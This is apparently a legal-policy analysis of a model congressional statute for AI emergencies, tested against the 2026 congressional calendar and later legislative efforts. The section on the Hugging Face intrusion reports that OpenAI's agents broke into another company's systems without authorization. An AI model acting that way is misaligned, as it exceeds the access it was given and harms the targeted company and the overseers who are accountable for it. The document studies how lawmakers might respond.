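| Developers must report and allow testing | Trade secrets | Low | Mostly settled | Forbid disclosure outside the government |
| A resolution extends restrictions on one company's model | Bill of attainder | Low to moderate | Prediction | Continue existing safety measures only |
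| An official limits a model's release | Prior restraint | Moderate | Prediction | Make the government go to court within ten days |
| An official shuts down a model before a hearing | Due process and users' speech rights | Moderate | Settled for real emergencies, prediction for AI | Give written evidence at once and a hearing within five days |
| An agency may take any action needed for AI safety | Delegation and major questions | High | Prediction | List each power, finding and time limit |
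| An official blocks publication of research | Prior restraint | Very high | Settled presumption, prediction for AI | Exclude research from interim orders |
| The law requires two-thirds of Congress to repeal the trigger | Limits on binding later Congresses | No legal force | Settled | Leave it out |
| One chamber or a committee can cancel an order | *Chadha* | Near-certain to fail | Settled | Require a joint resolution |

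## A model statute run against the events of 2026

A trigger that survives in court can still fail because members are out of town. The model statute below is hypothetical and combines the safer choices from the earlier sections. Applying it to the dates of two events in 2026 shows when Congress would have voted.

### The model statute

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI system can break into well-defended computer networks without a person directing each step |
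| Warning | A developer must tell GAO and the Commerce Department within 72 hours if a test, a rating under its own policy or an incident suggests that its system has this ability |
| Certifier for the vote | GAO has 21 days to decide whether the event has more likely than not occurred; if it gives no answer, the voting deadlines start anyway |
| Finding for interim powers | The Secretary of Commerce decides separately within the same 21 days; silence starts no powers |
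| Text | "That the interim authority applies for twelve months to the system in certification no. ___." |
| Votes | Committees have 14 calendar days, even during a recess. The House votes on Day 16 after certification and the Senate on Day 17. A chamber that is away votes on its second day of recorded votes after it returns |
| Interim powers | Commerce can require reports and tests for a year. It can limit a release for 45 days, but must ask a court to confirm the limit within ten |
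| Changes to these dates | Only an enacted joint resolution can shorten or extend the powers |

The text differs slightly from the one-sentence resolution suggested earlier, which would "extend" the interim authority. If the Secretary had made no finding, there would be no authority to extend, and the resolution would have no effect.

An incident alone does not trigger this statute, but GAO can treat one as evidence of ability. The dates below assume that both officials use all 21 days and then find that the event has occurred. They also assume that each chamber held recorded votes on the days it was scheduled to sit, and that the Senate votes on the House's resolution, though it can debate its own copy first.

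### When members were in Washington

Congress planned long breaks for August and the weeks before the November 3 election, as is typical in an election year, according to Roll Call's *Senate releases its 2026 calendar* (2025). On September 3, House leaders lengthened the second break by canceling votes for the last two weeks of the month, two days after Speaker Mike Johnson said he would keep to the calendar (ABC Audio's *Speaker Johnson, in reversal, cancels House votes, leaving few days in session* (2026)).

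| 2026 | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| July 24 to August 7 | Away | In session |
| August 8 to 30 | Away | Pro forma sessions only |
| August 31 to September 4 | In session | Pro forma sessions only |
| September 5 to 13 | Away | Pro forma sessions only |
| September 14 to 17 | In session | In session |
| September 18 to 30 | Away | In session |
| October 1 to November 8 | Away | Away |
| From November 9 | Post-election session | Post-election session |

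The Senate left early on August 8 after working overnight (States Newsroom, *US Senate leaves town for recess after passing stopgap spending bill*, 2026). It then held eleven pro forma sessions before resuming business on September 14 (Senate Democrats, *Schedule for Pro Forma Sessions and Monday September 14, 2026*, 2026). Senators had planned to work until October 2, according to the lobbying firm PSW (2026), but they left on September 30 after Democrats blocked a last Republican attempt to pass more bills (Goddard, *Senate Leaves Town Until After the Midterms*, 2026, quoting the Washington Post).

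In the 108 days from July 24 to November 8, the House and Senate were both in session on only four days. Both events tested here occurred during that period or just before it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's later report, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI told the public on July 21. OpenAI, METR and the AI safety group Redwood published detailed reports on August 26, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

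If OpenAI had sent its warning on July 21, GAO and the Secretary would have had until August 11. If Congress had been in session, the committees would have been discharged from the resolution on August 26, the day the reports appeared. The House and Senate would have voted on August 27 and 28, giving members a day or two to read the most important evidence.

With the recess, the House would have voted on September 1 and the Senate on September 15. The delay would have helped in this case, because senators would have had nearly three weeks to read the reports.

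A limit on releasing the model would have lasted until September 25, so both votes would have come before it expired, but the President's decision might not have. If Congress had sent him the resolution on September 16, he would have had until September 28 to sign or veto it. If he had waited until the last day, the limit would have expired three days before he acted. If he had then vetoed the resolution, the House could not have tried to override him until November 9.

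GAO might also have made a negative finding. On August 11 it would have had OpenAI's account and whatever Commerce had collected, but not the three reports. Breaking into one company does not prove that a system can break into well-defended networks in general, and a careful auditor might have wanted more evidence. The statute should therefore let GAO reopen a negative finding when new evidence arrives. Without that provision, an early negative finding would have stood even after August 26.

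### GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating on September 1 and began releasing the model on September 3. GAO and the Secretary would have had until September 22, five days after the House left on September 17. Both chambers would have voted on November 10, a week after the election.

The interim authority would have had no effect for most of the time that mattered. The limit on release would have started 19 days after the release began, because the Secretary used the full 21 days, and it would have expired on November 6, four days before the vote.

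Members voting on November 10 would have known who had won the election and how the model had behaved during 68 days of customer use. Republicans had lost both chambers but still controlled them until January, so some of those voting would have been about to leave office. A losing majority might feel freer to vote on the merits, but critics could fairly ask why it should decide a question that voters had just weighed.

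The House was away for 53 days before the election. Any 45-day power that began before September 25 would have expired before its members returned, however quickly the committees worked.

### Changing one number at a time

Each row below changes one rule or date and leaves the rest of the model statute alone.

| Change | Hugging Face: votes | Hugging Face: limit ends | Astra: votes | Astra: limit ends |
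|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | House September 1, Senate September 15 | September 25 | November 10 | November 6 |
| GAO and Commerce get 7 days | Same | September 11 | Same | October 23 |
| GAO and Commerce get 42 days | House September 17, Senate September 18 | October 16 | Same | November 27 |
| Committees get 7 days | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Committee days start only when a chamber returns | House September 15, Senate September 30 | Same | About December 1 | Same |
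| The limit lasts 75 days | Same | October 25 | Same | December 6 |
| Leaders must hold the vote within 30 days of certification | House September 1, Senate September 10 | Same | October 22 | Same |
| The warning comes earlier (July 16; August 7) | Same | September 20 | September 15 | October 12 |
| Commerce acts on the day of the warning | Same | September 4 | Same | October 16 |

Giving the officials less time makes the result worse. With seven days, no vote would have happened sooner, because members were away, and in both cases the limit would have expired before the Senate voted. Giving them 42 days looks better on every date in the table. GAO would have seen the August reports, and the limit would have outlasted both votes. But this was luck, because the House's vote on Hugging Face would have fallen on its last day before the election, and a warning sent one day later would have pushed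 it to November. In Astra's case, the limit would not have started until 40 days after the release.

It mattered here whether committee days counted during a recess. If they had not counted, the limit in the Hugging Face case would have ended five days before the Senate's vote. The length of the committee stage, which takes up much of the argument over fast tracks, made no difference.

Moving Astra's warning 25 days earlier, to OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out a Critical rating, would have brought the vote forward by 56 days and let Commerce act on August 28, before the release. The only other change that would have let Commerce act before the release is allowing it to act on the day of the warning, but the limit would then have expired even earlier. With a 75-day term as well, the limit would have lasted until November 15, past the vote but not past the President's last day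 to decide.

A longer term seems the most dependable fix because only a new law could change it, whereas House leaders could set aside a rule that made them call members back. The longer term would be harder on a developer whose model was safe, which makes the court's review in the first ten days more important. A 30-day voting rule would have ended the wait sooner, but it would have brought members back to vote on AI twelve days before an election, which few of them would have welcomed.

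### What Congress did

Members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The House recessed the same day, according to ASA's *This Week in Congress* (2026). When it returned for a week on August 31, it passed a bill to fund the government until December 11, which was the Speaker's main goal before the election.

Pressure rose in the week of September 7, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and published his warning. On September 9 Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session on AI, the Hindustan Times reported. Under the model statute, a special session in October would have allowed votes on Astra on October 8 and 9, a month before the limit expired. Without a trigger, members would have met with no agreed text and no required vote.

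On September 14, some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the break until Congress had passed AI safeguards (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026)). Johnson had said the day before that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. The House left for the break on September 17.

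In the Senate, Democrat Amy Klobuchar worked with Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune on a safety bill. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that people close to the talks thought the bill had the only realistic chance before the election. By September 16, the window for action before the election was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face intrusion and asked for answers by October 1, the day after the Senate left town.

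House Democrats were also planning for January. Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu met their party's leader, Hakeem Jeffries, to discuss a select committee on AI, which LaCasse says would have subpoena power. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed something similar for the Senate. A select committee would fit the model statute well. It could compel a developer to produce evidence during the 14 days, and leaders would not have to send the resolution to several committees, but the committee could not by itself guarantee a vote.

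Jeffries had still not ruled out the idea in October, according to Lau and colleagues. Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint House and Senate committee on AI, lost the contest to lead the Senate Democrats on December 1.

More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. They want it to assess AI incidents quickly, using members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies, and to advise Congress on a response. This is the closest Congress has come to setting up the model's warning stage, but a caucus cannot require a company to answer. House Democratic committee leaders also asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). That deadline is shorter than the model's 72 hours, but it isn't binding.

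On December 4, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law. Lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones or whether to create a new Senate committee. By then, 137 days had passed since OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents, and 94 days since it rated Astra Critical.

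The model statute would have put every member on record in that time, but probably would not have produced a law. On September 14, the day before the Senate would have voted on Hugging Face, Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

### Passing substantive rules now

The best argument against a trigger is that the event that would set it off has already happened. Lieu made this case in August, saying Congress needed to pass the AI Kill Switch Act within the year because advanced models were "already doing" unauthorized hacks of other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). By then Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents. On this view, a trigger lets members look responsible while they put off the decision. Lieu compares his bill to car crash tests, which leave a company free to design its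 product.

Enacting rules now would also avoid the constraints of the congressional calendar, because a duty to report incidents or maintain a way to shut a model down applies year-round. A trigger would not take fewer votes to enact, since it also has to pass the Senate and get the President's signature.

Supporters should pass good rules when they have the votes, but they lacked the votes in 2026, and the proposed rules would have missed part of what happened. Astra's rating was not an incident, so the Kill Switch Act would not have applied to it. Lieu acknowledges that the bill does not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. A trigger could win over members who would accept limits on models that cross a set threshold but not on today's models. The number of such members is unknown, and some might support a trigger only because they expect it to do nothing, as some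 supporters of the Medicare funding warning apparently did.

One bill can include both approaches. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act in November to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build new models. Requirements like these would give a certifier evidence well before any vote.

### Giving an agency standing power

Unlike Congress, an agency does not recess for 53 days before an election. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could have issued a provisional order on September 1 that lasted until October 16, and then a final order that lasted until January 14, 2027. The orders would have run without a gap, and members of Congress would not have had to judge a technical dispute. Representative Ro Khanna wants to go further and create a regulator like those for nuclear energy and aviation, whose staff would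 already know the technology when something went wrong.

This case is strong on speed, but it depends on the President, whose Commerce Secretary would decide whether to act. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. His administration restricted Anthropic's models in June, so it is not opposed to every intervention, but it alone would decide when to intervene and against whom. Under the model statute, GAO could start a vote even if the Secretary did nothing.

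A President's veto reduces that advantage. With Trump in office, both designs might have left Astra unrestricted, and the trigger would mainly have added a recorded vote, which has some value to voters but does not make a model safer. The trigger is more useful when the President favors action and Congress has doubts, because the stronger powers would end unless members approved them.

### Relying on ordinary procedure

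There are reasons to take Johnson's view seriously. A vote on September 15 would have come amid public alarm, three days after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace of development. Waiting gave voters a say. In one exit poll, 56% called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A Congress elected on that question arguably has a better claim to settle it than the outgoing one.

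Congress can also act through ordinary procedure when enough members agree. On November 9, their first day back, senators voted 73 to 25 to advance a federal permitting bill with provisions to protect electricity customers from data-center costs. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip export limits to the annual defense bill. A majority too small to override a veto can still hold hearings and refuse to fund agencies, as Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out, and neither power requires the President's consent.

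But these successes are weak evidence of how Congress would respond to a dangerous model. The permitting bill had broad support, and the chip limits depended on a defense bill that Congress passes every year. Semafor's *House calendar crunch leaves unfinished business* (2026) reported that even the defense bill was delayed until after the election because the House had run out of working days. Bargaining with the White House may also draw Congress toward other subjects. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the administration's March framework. The requests he listed from the framework cover children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, and none concerns what a new model can do.
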